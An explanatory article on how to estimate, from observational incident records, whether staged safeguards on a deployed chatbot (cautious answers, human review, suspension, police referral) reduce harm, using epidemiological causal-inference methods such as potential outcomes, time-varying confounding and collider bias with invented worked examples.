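# Estimating whether a series of AI deployment safeguards reduces harm from observational incident data

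## What does it mean to say that a series of safeguards reduces harm?

A company that runs an AI chatbot can respond to a dangerous user in stages. It can make the chatbot's answers more cautious, have an employee read the conversations, suspend or close the account, and, in the most serious cases, tell the police. Each of these is a safeguard, meaning an action on a deployed AI system or its user that is meant to lower the chance of harm. A warning sign, such as a flagged conversation or a high risk score, triggers the safeguard. Such signs are good triggers because they predict harm.

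Whether a series of safeguards reduces harm is a causal question, and most of the evidence is observational, meaning that it comes from a company's ordinary operating records rather than experiments. Epidemiologists have worked on the same problem for decades, studying patients whose doctors change the drug or dose as the disease changes. Most of the methods come from epidemiology, where the equivalent of a safeguard is called a "treatment".

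### The safeguards on ChatGPT in 2026

OpenAI described its series of safeguards piece by piece during 2026, starting with memory across conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), posted on 14 May, introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier exchanges that bear on safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. They are meant to help ChatGPT recognize requests that look harmless alone but alarming alongside what the same person wrote earlier.

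When ChatGPT has such a note, it answers more cautiously. It may try to calm the situation, refuse to give particular details or suggest something safer. In May this covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that at the end of October OpenAI also promised that, whenever a user's recent chats show signs of possible violence, ChatGPT would answer more conservatively about information that could be misused.

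The next stage is human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (post, 28 April 2026) says that automated tools flag accounts and conversations, and trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, and it may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the level of risk. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police, and it may do so even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time.

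In the autumn, OpenAI announced intermediate steps. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which describes a separate series of steps for people who try to find or generate sexual material about children. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that the user first sees a warning that explains the harm and points to specialist support, then ChatGPT removes the conversation, and then the user loses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the police.

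Some users skip the early steps, because a serious enough first offence leads straight to a ban. Each step can also change what the user does next. Someone whose chat ends abruptly may calm down, or may rephrase the question, open a second account or move to another company's chatbot. Any of these reactions changes the warning signs OpenAI uses to decide what to do next.

### What OpenAI has published about effectiveness

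The most specific figures are in the May post. In tests that ran over several conversations, the updates raised the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. Within a single long conversation, the rate rose by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gives no starting rates in the text, so the 52% improvement could be a rise from 10 safe responses in 100 to about 15, or from 60 to about 91.

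These rates measure how often the model gave the intended response in conversations that OpenAI designed to emulate high-risk situations. Nobody was in danger in the tests. The rates are useful because a safeguard has to activate to help anyone, but they don't measure how many people who receive a cautious answer go on to hurt themselves or someone else, or how many would have done so after an ordinary answer. The scores OpenAI reports for the summaries don't measure this either. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score suggests that some summaries contain mistakes, in which case some of the extra caution reaches the wrong people.

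The November figures concern detection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new image classifier, a program that scores uploaded pictures for signs of child sexual abuse, would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. The main benefit would be that reviewers waste less time. The article also mentions that two academics who advised on the warnings had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, but it gives no results.

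In a post of 30 October, OpenAI claimed that it made over 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 and that these "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give the count for any earlier quarter, the number of users or conversations involved, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to an arrest. The count can rise because more users are dangerous, because ChatGPT has more users, because detection has improved, or because reviewers have lowered their threshold for referral. It measures how often OpenAI used the safeguard. To tell whether the safeguard prevents violence, we would also need to know what happened after the referrals and what would have happened without them.

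OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that. The reports are to cover violence prevention and "the effectiveness of our safeguards", starting with the period from July to December 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not listed the measures they will include. For now, the public record contains test scores, detection rates and a count of referrals, but no comparison of harm with and without any of the safeguards.

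### Units, time steps and notation

Such a comparison needs a unit, the thing that receives the safeguards and has the outcome. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024) lists the ways a developer can restrict a model after release: block certain users, limit how many prompts they may send, filter the model's outputs, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. Blocking and prompt limits can act on one account at a time. A new filter or a shutdown usually reaches every account at once, leaving no unaffected accounts for comparison. The unit then has to be the whole deployed system, compared before and after the change or with other systems, and there are far fewer deployed systems than accounts.

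A single conversation is too small a unit for the ChatGPT series, because the summaries are designed to carry information from one conversation to the next. The account is a more workable unit, but people cause the harm, and one person can hold several accounts. If OpenAI closes an account and its owner opens another, the records may list the banned account as having no later harm and the new account as having a violent owner. OpenAI's practice of banning a person's other accounts reduces this problem to the extent that OpenAI can link them.

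The analysis has to divide time into steps, because inferring cause depends on the order of events. A day is about the longest step that separates a 24-hour pause from what follows it. With monthly steps, a warning, a pause and a closure could all fall in the same step, and their order would be lost. The drawback of short steps is that most will contain no serious harm, because serious harm is rare.

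Two decisions are enough to show every difficulty that matters. Take accounts that have just had a first flagged conversation, and use four symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | early safeguard | 1 if ChatGPT answers more cautiously from day 0, otherwise 0 |
| L1 | warning sign | 1 if the account has a second flagged conversation in the first week, otherwise 0 |
| A1 | later safeguard | 1 if OpenAI suspends the account at the end of that week, otherwise 0 |
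| Y | harm | 1 if the owner does serious harm between then and day 90, otherwise 0 |

The letters follow the order in time: A0, then L1, then A1, then Y. (A fuller version would also count harm in the first week.)

Y can show whether safeguards reduce harm only if it counts harm wherever it happens, which also makes it hard to record. AI incident records usually define an incident as an event in which a deployed AI system was involved in harm or near harm. If Y counted only incidents that involve ChatGPT, a permanent ban would look almost perfect, because a person without access can't use ChatGPT. Y would still be 0 if that person committed the same crime with the help of another chatbot, or without one.

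### Potential outcomes and confounding

One of the news reports OpenAI linked to in support of its claim about referrals is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. As Rijo retells it, the man was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, the FBI alerted the Brazilian authorities, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Whether the referral saved the child's life depends on what the man would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

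Statisticians write the problem down with potential outcomes. Y(a0, a1) is the outcome that an account would have if the early safeguard were set to a0 and the later one to a1. With two decisions, each of them yes or no, every account has four potential outcomes:

- Y(0,0), with neither safeguard
- Y(1,0), with cautious answers only
- Y(0,1), with suspension only
- Y(1,1), with both

The effect of both safeguards together on one account is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). We can observe at most one of these terms, so the effect on an individual account stays unknown. But we can sometimes use data to estimate the average effect, which is the share of accounts that would end in harm under (1,1) minus the share that would under (0,0). An estimand is an exact quantity of this sort, with its population, period and two alternatives specified.

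The step from records to potential outcomes relies on an assumption called consistency, which holds that the outcome observed for an account equals its potential outcome under the safeguards it actually received. Those safeguards can differ from the written policy. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT* cites a finding by Common Sense Media, a non-profit, that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late, or never, after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. An analyst who coded all those families as having received an alert would be estimating the effect of an alert that many of them did not receive.

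Suppose an analyst with good records simply compares suspended accounts with the rest. Here are invented figures for 100,000 accounts, none of which received the early safeguard (A0 = 0). The harm rates are far higher than real ones could be, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Second flag (L1) | Suspended (A1) | Accounts | Later harm (Y) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
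| yes | no | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| no | yes | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| no | no | 88,000 | 176 | 0.2% |

The invented figures assume that suspension halves the risk of harm, and within each level of the warning sign, suspended accounts do have half the risk of the others. Overall, however, 162 of the 10,000 suspended accounts (1.62%) end in harm, compared with 256 of the 90,000 others (0.28%), which makes suspension appear to multiply the risk almost sixfold. This happens because reviewers suspended mostly accounts with a second flag, which were twenty times as dangerous to begin with. This is confounding, in which a common cause, or a marker of one, influences both who gets the safeguard and who does harm, and its influence is mistaken for an effect of the safeguard. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because they are sicker to begin with.

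Random assignment removes the confounding because an account's danger no longer affects whether it gets the safeguard. If OpenAI tossed a coin to decide whether to suspend each of the 100,000 accounts, each half would contain about 5,000 accounts with a second flag and 45,000 without. The suspended half would have about 145 cases of harm (100 from accounts with a second flag and 45 from the rest) and the other half about 290 (200 and 90), so comparing the two would show that suspension halves harm. Random assignment also balances, apart from chance, everything that the records leave out, such as a tone in the messages that worries an experienced reviewer, which no analysis of existing records can do. But hardly anyone would accept a coin toss to decide whether to tell the police about a credible threat, which is one reason why observational estimates are still needed.

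When suspensions are not decided by a coin flip, the analyst can still compare suspended and unsuspended accounts with the same second-flag status. Applying the risks under suspension to all 10,000 accounts with a second flag and all 90,000 without gives an expected harm of 200 + 90 = 290 cases. Applying the risks without suspension gives 400 + 180 = 580. Suspension therefore halves the expected harm, as before, provided that nothing other than the flag influenced both the reviewers' decisions and the harm. The calculation was simple because A0 was the same for every account. If some accounts had cautious answers and others did not, the second flag would be partly a result of the first safeguard, and grouping accounts by it would no longer ensure a fair comparison.

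### Three meanings of "it works"

Someone who asks whether OpenAI's safeguards work may have any of three comparisons in mind. The invented accounts illustrate how much the three answers can differ.

A legislator or a bereaved family would probably mean **harm under the whole series compared with harm under no safeguards at all**. In the example, 580 of the 100,000 accounts end in harm if nobody acts. If OpenAI suspends exactly the accounts with a second flag, the number falls to 380 (200 among the flagged and 180 among the rest). An analyst has to define "no safeguards", because OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with violence before any flag exists, and the imagined ChatGPT without safeguards might or might not still refuse. A company's own records help least with this comparison, since OpenAI does not run a ChatGPT that ignores threats.

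Product teams often need to know whether adding or removing one step in a series of safeguards reduces harm. The 24-hour pause and the automatic ending of chats were each added to an existing series, so the relevant comparison is between that series with and without the new step. The later steps stay in force in both cases, but they apply to different people because the new step changes the warning signs that trigger them.

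Suppose OpenAI adds cautious answers at day 0 and the number of accounts with a second flag drops from 10,000 to 6,000. If the 4,000 accounts that no longer get a second flag have become as harmless as the unflagged ones, harm falls from 380 cases to 308. But if their owners have only learned to keep their plans out of the chat, their risk is still 4%, and no reviewer suspends them because nothing triggers a review. Harm then rises to 460 cases (120 among the accounts still flagged, 160 among those 4,000, and 180 among the rest). That is still fewer than the 580 cases expected with no safeguards, but the newest safeguard has increased harm. Second flags drop by the same amount in both cases, so a fall in warning signs after a new safeguard is poor evidence of a fall in harm, though a company can measure it easily and will be tempted to publish it.

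**A different trigger threshold** leaves the steps the same and changes only the level of risk that sets them off. Most public argument about AI companies and the police is about this threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting police to alarming chats before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The complaint was that the threshold for a referral had been too high. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's plan to apply the stricter limits on answers to users it predicts are under 18 "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent", which amounts to a threshold of zero for that group.

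Changing the threshold changes the decision only for accounts between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose a lower threshold leads to the suspension of 5,000 more accounts in the invented example, that 1% of them would otherwise end in harm, and that suspension halves this rate as before. Harm then falls by 25 cases, from 380 to 355, which takes 200 suspensions for each case prevented, compared with 50 under the original rule. A company can therefore truthfully report that suspension prevents harm and still have no answer for a critic who wants the threshold lower or higher. The answer depends on accounts near the threshold, and the average effect over all suspended accounts gives little information about those.

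## Why does comparing users with the same warning signs give the wrong answer?

Grouping the 100,000 invented accounts by flag status gave a fair comparison only because none of the accounts had received the early safeguard. The examples from here on use a second invented data set, in which some accounts did receive it.

Each of 20,000 accounts has just had a first flagged conversation. A coin toss gives half of them more cautious answers from day 0 (A0 = 1) and the other half ordinary answers (A0 = 0). During the first week some users escalate, for example from angry remarks about a colleague to questions about where he parks his car, and the company's tools flag every escalation (L1 = 1). Reviewers suspend some accounts at the end of the week (A1 = 1). Y is the number of account owners who then do serious harm by day 90.

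| Cautious answers (A0) | Flagged escalation (L1) | Suspended (A1) | Accounts | Harms (Y) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 3,200 | 384 | 12% |
| no | no | yes | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| no | yes | no | 1,200 | 384 | 32% |
| no | yes | yes | 4,800 | 1,344 | 28% |
| yes | no | no | 4,800 | 672 | 14% |
| yes | no | yes | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| yes | yes | no | 800 | 272 | 34% |
| yes | yes | yes | 3,200 | 960 | 30% |

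The harm rates in this example are again far too high to be realistic, and the example ignores chance variation. It also assigns the early safeguard by coin toss. In real records, the early safeguard would go mostly to the more dangerous accounts, which would add ordinary confounding. The coin toss removes that confounding, which makes it easier to see the error that comes from comparing users with the same warning signs.

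### How the accounts were made

An analyst would have only the table. But since the accounts are imaginary, we also know the process that produced them.

Half of the accounts belong to people with harmful intent, but nobody recorded which ones. The coin toss splits these people evenly, so 5,000 get cautious answers and 5,000 get ordinary ones. With ordinary answers, 40% of users without harmful intent escalate, compared with 80% of users with it. Cautious answers lower both rates by 20 points, to 20% and 60%. Reviewers look only at the flag. They suspend 80% of the flagged accounts. They also suspend 20% of the rest, perhaps for unrelated violations.

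Every account starts with a 6% risk of harm. Intent adds 24 percentage points, an escalation adds 10, and suspension subtracts 4. The example assumes that an escalation raises the risk as well as revealing it, because the user comes away with a better plan. Cautious answers affect harm only by preventing escalations.

One row is enough to check that the process matches the table. Of the 10,000 accounts with ordinary answers, 6,000 escalate, and 4,000 of those 6,000 have intent. Without suspension, the average risk among the accounts that escalate is therefore 6 + (2/3 × 24) + 10 = 32%, which matches the table's 384 harms among 1,200 accounts.

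Epidemiologists would draw this process as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each factor to everything it directly influences. The diagram has six arrows:

- from cautious answers to escalation
- from intent to escalation
- from intent to harm
- from escalation to suspension
- from escalation to harm
- from suspension to harm

Escalation influences both suspension and harm, so it confounds any comparison of suspended with unsuspended accounts. This is time-varying confounding, because escalation changes during the study and affects a later decision. The early safeguard also affects escalation, which is the warning sign for the later safeguard. Epidemiologists call this feedback. Variables with both roles are familiar in medicine. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives the example of an outcome measured partway through a study, which can lie on the path to the later outcome and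 also confound the next exposure.

The diagram has no arrow from intent to suspension because reviewers in the example know nothing about a user's intent beyond what the flag reveals. Among accounts with the same recorded history, suspension is therefore random. This condition is called sequential exchangeability. Real reviewers may well violate it, but the example assumes it holds, so none of the errors below come from reviewers acting on information missing from the records.

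### Three answers to one question

Suppose the company wants to know how much both safeguards together reduce harm, compared with neither.

The crude comparison uses the 4,400 accounts that received both safeguards and the 4,400 that received neither. The first group had 1,080 harms (24.5%) and the second had 768 (17.5%), so the safeguards appear to raise the risk by 7.1 percentage points. As in the simpler example, this is because about 73% of the accounts with both safeguards had escalated, against 27% of those with neither, and the flag led to most of the suspensions in the first group.

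An analyst might try to correct the comparison by stratifying, which means comparing only accounts with the same warning sign. Among accounts without a flag, the risk is 10% with both safeguards and 12% with neither. Among flagged accounts, it is 30% with both and 32% with neither. The safeguards now appear to lower the risk by 2 percentage points in each group.

The true reduction is 6 points. Under the process described above, 18% of the accounts would end in harm if all of them had both safeguards, and 24% if none had either. (The g-formula can recover both figures from the table without any knowledge of intent.)

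| Comparison of both safeguards with neither | Difference in risk |
|---|---|
| Crude | +7.1 points |
| Within flag levels | −2 points |
| Truth | −6 points |

In this case, stratifying correctly shows that the safeguards reduce harm, but it estimates that they prevent 200 harms per 10,000 accounts when they would prevent 600. A company weighing 200 prevented harms against the burden of suspending thousands of mostly harmless people could reasonably decide to drop the whole series. Averaging the two groups differently would not help, because both show a difference of −2 percentage points, so any weighted average is also −2 rather than the correct −6.

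This comparison can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, describe an imaginary trial of 32,000 people with HIV in which the treatment has no effect on anyone. Half the patients, chosen at random, get the first treatment. The chance of getting the second is 40% for patients with a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and 80% for patients with a low count. Patients treated twice have an average health score 13.3 points lower than patients never treated, where higher scores mean better health. Among patients with the same cell count, whether high or low, the average is still 8 points lower for those treated twice. The treatment therefore looks harmful, even though the trial randomised both decisions and nobody dropped out.

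*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses an imaginary cohort of 15,000 people and lists all four potential outcomes for each group, so readers can look up the true effect. Two successive exposures together lower the risk from 66% to 48%. The crude figures are 39% without the exposures and 51% with them. Standard adjustment for the intermediate factor gives 59% for both, which would suggest that the exposures do nothing. That null result averages two wrong estimates, an apparent 10-point reduction in risk at one level of the factor and an apparent 10-point increase at the other. An analyst who trusted these estimates might recommend the exposures for one group and warn the other against them.

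The bias can make a real benefit look smaller, hide it, or show an effect where there is none. Its size depends on quantities the analyst usually can't observe, such as how common harmful intent is.

### Where the missing four points go

The stratified estimate of −2 is the sum of one part for each safeguard. Suspension contributes −4, which is correct because suspended accounts have a risk 4 points lower in all four pairs of rows that differ only in suspension. Cautious answers contribute +2. In every pair of rows with the same flag and suspension status, accounts with cautious answers have a risk 2 points higher than accounts with ordinary answers (for example, 14% against 12% among unflagged accounts that kept their access).

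The true effect of cautious answers, with suspension held fixed, is −2 points, because they prevent escalation in 20% of accounts and each escalation adds 10 points of risk. The stratified comparison is therefore off by 4 points, and all of that error is in its estimate for the early safeguard.

Half of the error comes from excluding the safeguard's benefit. Cautious answers reduce harm only by preventing the escalation that gets accounts flagged, which they do for 2,000 of every 10,000 accounts. Comparing flagged accounts with flagged accounts, and unflagged with unflagged, holds escalation constant, so the estimate leaves out the effect of the escalations prevented. If this were the only problem, the early safeguard would appear to have no effect.

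The same problem arises in hospital studies. *Adjusting for time‐varying confounders in survival analysis* (Seaman, Dukes and colleagues, 2019) discusses studies of whether pneumonia caught in hospital shortens the lives of critically ill patients. Sicker patients are more likely to catch pneumonia, so researchers may want to adjust for how sick each patient is. But pneumonia also makes patients sicker, which is one of the ways it kills them, so adjusting for sickness at each point in time removes those deaths from the estimate.

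The other half of the error is collider bias. A collider is a factor that two other factors both influence, so that two arrows meet at it in the diagram. Escalation is one, with arrows from cautious answers and from intent. The coin toss made intent equally common among accounts with and without cautious answers, at 50%. Sorting the accounts by flag undoes that balance:

| | Ordinary answers | Cautious answers |
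|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts with intent | 4,000 of 6,000 (67%) | 3,000 of 4,000 (75%) |
| Unflagged accounts with intent | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | 2,000 of 6,000 (33%) |

A user who escalates despite cautious answers is more likely to intend harm than one who escalates in an ordinary conversation. Unflagged users who got cautious answers are also more likely to intend harm, because some of them would have escalated in an ordinary conversation. Within each flag level, users who got cautious answers are therefore 8.3 percentage points more likely to have harmful intent than those who got ordinary answers. Harmful intent adds 24 points of risk, so the comparison makes the early safeguard look 2 points worse than it is.

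The cautious answers prevented 2,000 accounts from escalating, which moved them from the flagged group to the unflagged one. Half of these accounts have intent, a lower share than among the accounts that would have been flagged under ordinary answers (67%) and a higher share than among the unflagged (25%). Moving them therefore raises the share of accounts with intent in both groups, even though nobody's intent has changed.

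The two halves of the error have different causes, and either can occur without the other. If escalation were only a symptom of intent and added no risk itself, cautious answers would have no effect on harm and there would be no benefit to block, but they would still look 2 points harmful within each flag level. Hernán and Robins's HIV trial is an example. If the company could instead measure intent perfectly and compare accounts with the same intent and flags, the collider bias would disappear, but the early safeguard would appear to do nothing and the estimate for the whole series would be −4 instead of −6. Better information about users, however good, would therefore remove only half of the error as long as the analyst keeps comparing accounts with the same flag.

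The error can also favor the safeguard. Some users may react to a cautious answer by rephrasing and pressing harder. If cautious answers raised both escalation rates by 10 points instead of lowering them by 20, the early safeguard would increase harm by 1 point. Stratifying would still make it appear to reduce harm, by about 0.6 points among flagged accounts and 2 points among unflagged ones. The comparison would leave out the added escalations, and the flagged group would gain people who escalated only because the cautious answers annoyed them.

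### When stratifying is right

Comparing accounts with the same warning signs works well for the last safeguard in a series. In the table, the estimated effect of suspending an account at the end of the first week, given everything that has happened so far, is consistently −4 points, which is correct. The flag comes before the suspension, so stratifying by it removes the confounding without blocking any of the suspension's effect. A reviewer deciding what to do next could use that figure, but it can't be used to judge whether the early safeguard was worth having.

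The comparison should usually hold the earlier safeguards constant too. In the example this makes no difference, because reviewers ignore whether an account had cautious answers. But suppose reviewers felt less urgency about accounts already under some restriction, and suspended only 40% of flagged accounts with cautious answers but still 80% of those without. Pooling all flagged accounts would then give a difference of −4.8 points, because the suspended accounts would come mostly from the group with ordinary answers, where a flag is weaker evidence of intent. Comparing only accounts with the same early safeguard brings the estimate back to −4. An analyst can also restrict the study to accounts with no earlier safeguard, much as drug researchers restrict some studies to patients who have not taken the drug before.

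Either approach needs an accurate record of whether the earlier safeguard was active. Hernán and Robins point out that random errors in the record of past treatment can make a later treatment that does nothing appear to have an effect, although many people assume such errors can only hide effects. If a company's log records that an account received cautious answers whenever the feature was switched on, even when it failed to activate, grouping accounts by that log would only partly correct the comparison.

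Stratifying can also work for a whole series if the earlier safeguards don't affect the warning sign. In the example, if cautious answers had not changed the escalation rates, they would have had no effect on harm, and both the true effect of the two safeguards together and the stratified estimate would have been −4. Some warning signs meet this condition, such as a prior conviction for violence or a flag dated before the first safeguard, because nothing the company did afterwards could have caused them. Shinozaki and Suzuki call this assumption implausible for factors that people's exposures can affect, and it would be an odd assumption for ChatGPT, since its cautious answers are partly meant to calm users down.

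The warning sign and the earlier safeguard must also have no unrecorded cause in common. Suppose cautious answers don't affect escalation, but the company introduced them first in countries where its flagging tool is more sensitive, and its records omit the country. Accounts with cautious answers would then have more flags for a reason unrelated to the answers, and comparing accounts with the same flag status would again mix up the effect of the early safeguard with that of intent. Hernán and Robins also count this as feedback, because the bias is the same and analysts can't tell the two situations apart from the recorded data. In the invented data, a coin toss decides which accounts get cautious answers, so the answers must be the reason flags are less common with them (40% of accounts against 60%).

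The coin toss also lets us compare accounts with and without the early safeguard while ignoring the flags. Of the 10,000 accounts with cautious answers, 2,024 end in harm, compared with 2,176 of the 10,000 others, a difference of −1.5 points. This correctly estimates the effect of adding cautious answers while the reviewers carry on as before, which is a slightly different question. With fewer flags, the reviewers suspend fewer accounts (4,400 instead of 5,600), which reduces the 2-point benefit by half a point. Adding the −1.5 to the −4 for suspension gives −5.5, which understates the benefit of the series because the −1.5 includes the effect of losing 1,200 suspensions that would still take place if every account were suspended.

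### Why regression does not help

Few analysts would work from a table with eight rows. They would fit a regression, an equation that predicts harm from the safeguards and the warning sign together, and read the effect of each safeguard from its coefficient, the number that multiplies it. For the invented accounts the best-fitting equation, in percentage points, is

risk = 12 + 2·A0 + 20·L1 − 4·A1

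This reproduces the risk in all eight rows exactly. A check of its predictions would find no error at all, and yet the coefficient of +2 for cautious answers has the wrong sign. A regression coefficient describes how risk differs between accounts that are alike in everything else in the equation, so including the flag amounts to comparing accounts with the same flag. (The coefficient of the flag itself is misleading too. Escalation adds 10 points of risk, and the other 10 come from the intent that tends to go with it.)

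Leaving the flag out also gives a wrong answer. An equation with only the two safeguards makes suspension appear to raise the risk by 7.7 points, because it counts the higher risk of flagged accounts as an effect of suspending them. A single regression can't estimate the effects of both safeguards, because the analyst has to adjust for the flag to estimate the effect of suspension but must not adjust for it to estimate the effect of cautious answers.

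With 100 time steps and one yes-or-no decision at each, there are 2^100 possible sequences of safeguards, far more than there are users in the world, so analysts need some kind of model. One common choice is to count how many safeguards each account received and assume that each has the same effect. Hernán and Robins use this model to show that the bias remains even after simplifying. Applied to the invented accounts, with the flag included, the model gives a reduction of 0.4 points per safeguard, or 0.8 points for both, when the true reduction is 6. Matching each suspended account with an unsuspended one that has the same flags fails for the same reason. A more flexible machine-learning model would also fail if the analyst used it to predict harm from the safeguards and the flags and then compared predictions for accounts with the same flags.

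Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) state in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that standard adjustment is biased when confounders that change over time are "also affected by previous treatment." Sterne's slides *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study* give figures for zidovudine, an early HIV drug. Before adjustment, the death rate among treated patients was 3.6 times that of untreated patients. The ratio was 2.3 after standard adjustment and 0.7 with a method designed for feedback.

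The problem is just as common outside medicine. *Temporal effects of maternal psychological distress on child mental health problems* (Hope, Pearce and colleagues, 2018) studied 12,201 British families to find out whether a mother's distress affects her child's mental health. Poverty, unemployment and separation can cause both distress in mothers and problems in children, so the analysis had to adjust for them. But a mother's distress can also lead to unemployment or separation, and standard regression would have left any harm the child suffered as a result out of the estimate. It would also have introduced collider bias if an unrecorded factor influenced both the family's circumstances and the child. Hope and colleagues gave both reasons for choosing another method.

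### Robins and the healthy worker

Researchers discovered the problem while studying factory workers. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) recounts how Robins, a physician, helped found an occupational health clinic at Yale and testified in workers' compensation cases. He was regularly asked whether chemicals at work had more likely than not caused a death or an illness. He took courses in biostatistics to learn how to answer, but found that most biostatisticians declined to try, because they believed that only randomised trials could establish causes and it would be unethical to expose workers to poisons at random.

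In 1982 he read a paper by Ethel Gilbert on the healthy worker survivor effect. People who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to workplace chemicals. The workers with the longest exposure are therefore the ones who stayed healthy enough to keep working, and this can make a poison look harmless. *Occupational exposures and kidney cancer among 25 000 male offshore petroleum industry workers* describes a modern example. Offshore workers have to renew a medical certificate every two years, and they can lose it because of obesity, high blood pressure or diabetes. These conditions may also raise the risk of kidney cancer. So the workers most likely to get the disease may leave early with little exposure, which can weaken or reverse the association between exposure and cancer.

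In 1986 Robins showed, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, that adjusting for whether someone still has the job can fail to solve this problem. If exposure makes some workers ill enough to leave, then earlier exposure affects employment status, which in turn affects later exposure. In the same way, the answers a user received affect escalation, which in turn affects suspension. Standard analyses may then underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for employment status. Robins reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found that arsenic raised mortality from lung cancer and from all causes combined, two effects that the standard methods had not detected.

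With AI safeguards, the selection works in the opposite direction. Workers who become ill leave a harmful exposure, which makes it look safer than it is. But users who show warning signs get more of a helpful safeguard, so the safeguard looks less effective than it is, or even dangerous.

Robins solved this by treating the records as if they came from a randomised trial in which someone had erased the file of assignments. Each worker in this imaginary trial has a protocol, which is a plan of exposure over time. Robins aimed to compare deaths between protocols, instead of between workers who had the same job status during that time.

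## Which strategies should be compared, and from what moment?

A strategy, or protocol in Robins's sense, is a rule that fixes which safeguard an account gets at each time. Before choosing a statistical method, an analyst has to decide which strategies to compare and when to start counting harm. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* that mistakes at this stage sometimes explain more of the disagreement between observational studies and randomised trials than confounding does.

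### Static, dynamic and random strategies

A static strategy fixes every safeguard decision in advance, regardless of what the user does, as in "always suspend" or "never suspend". A dynamic strategy bases each decision on the warning signs so far, as in "suspend if the account has a second flag" or "suspend once the risk score rises above c".

With two decisions, A0 and A1, and one warning sign, L1, there are eight deterministic strategies. The early safeguard is either on or off, and the later one can follow four rules: suspend nobody, suspend everybody, suspend the flagged accounts, or suspend the unflagged ones. Four of the eight strategies are static. Two of the four dynamic strategies make no sense, since they would suspend only the users who had calmed down. The other two suspend flagged accounts, after either cautious or ordinary answers, and only these two resemble what companies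 do.

A dynamic strategy has potential outcomes too. Under "cautious answers, then suspend if flagged", an account's outcome is Y(1,1) if its owner would escalate despite the cautious answers, and Y(1,0) if not. The same strategy therefore leads to different safeguards for different accounts.

Strategies can also have a random element. *gfoRmula* (Lin, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) describes any strategy by the probability of treatment at each time, given the recorded history. A strategy is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1, and random otherwise. A company that has twice as many flags as its reviewers can read and picks half of them at random is following a random dynamic strategy, even if it has not written the strategy down.

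Lin and colleagues also allow rules that depend on the decision people would have made without any intervention at that moment. An example is "Let reviewers decide as usual, but also suspend anyone with a score above 0.9," which would suit a company that trusts its reviewers but wants an automatic backstop. Estimating the effect of such a rule generally takes stronger assumptions than estimating the effect of a rule based only on recorded signs.

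### Why "banned against not banned" is not a choice between policies

Few companies would adopt a static strategy. Suspending every account with one flagged conversation would shut out crime novelists and worried parents, and never suspending anyone would leave an account open after its owner had announced an attack. OpenAI's stricter answers for users under 18 come close to a static rule, but they depend on a prediction of the user's age.

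Few accounts follow a static strategy for long. In Hernán and Robins's example of people with HIV over 60 months, "always treat" means treatment in every month and "never treat" means treatment in none, but most people are treated in some months and not others. Similarly, an account suspended on day 12 of 90 has followed neither "always suspend" nor "never suspend".

An account suspended on day 12 followed the strategy "suspend at the second flag" if its second flag came that day. An account that never had a second flag and kept its access for all 90 days also followed that strategy. One policy therefore produces both suspended and unsuspended accounts, and comparing the two groups means comparing accounts to which the policy applied differently. A company can only choose a rule, and some accounts will be suspended under any rule it would consider.

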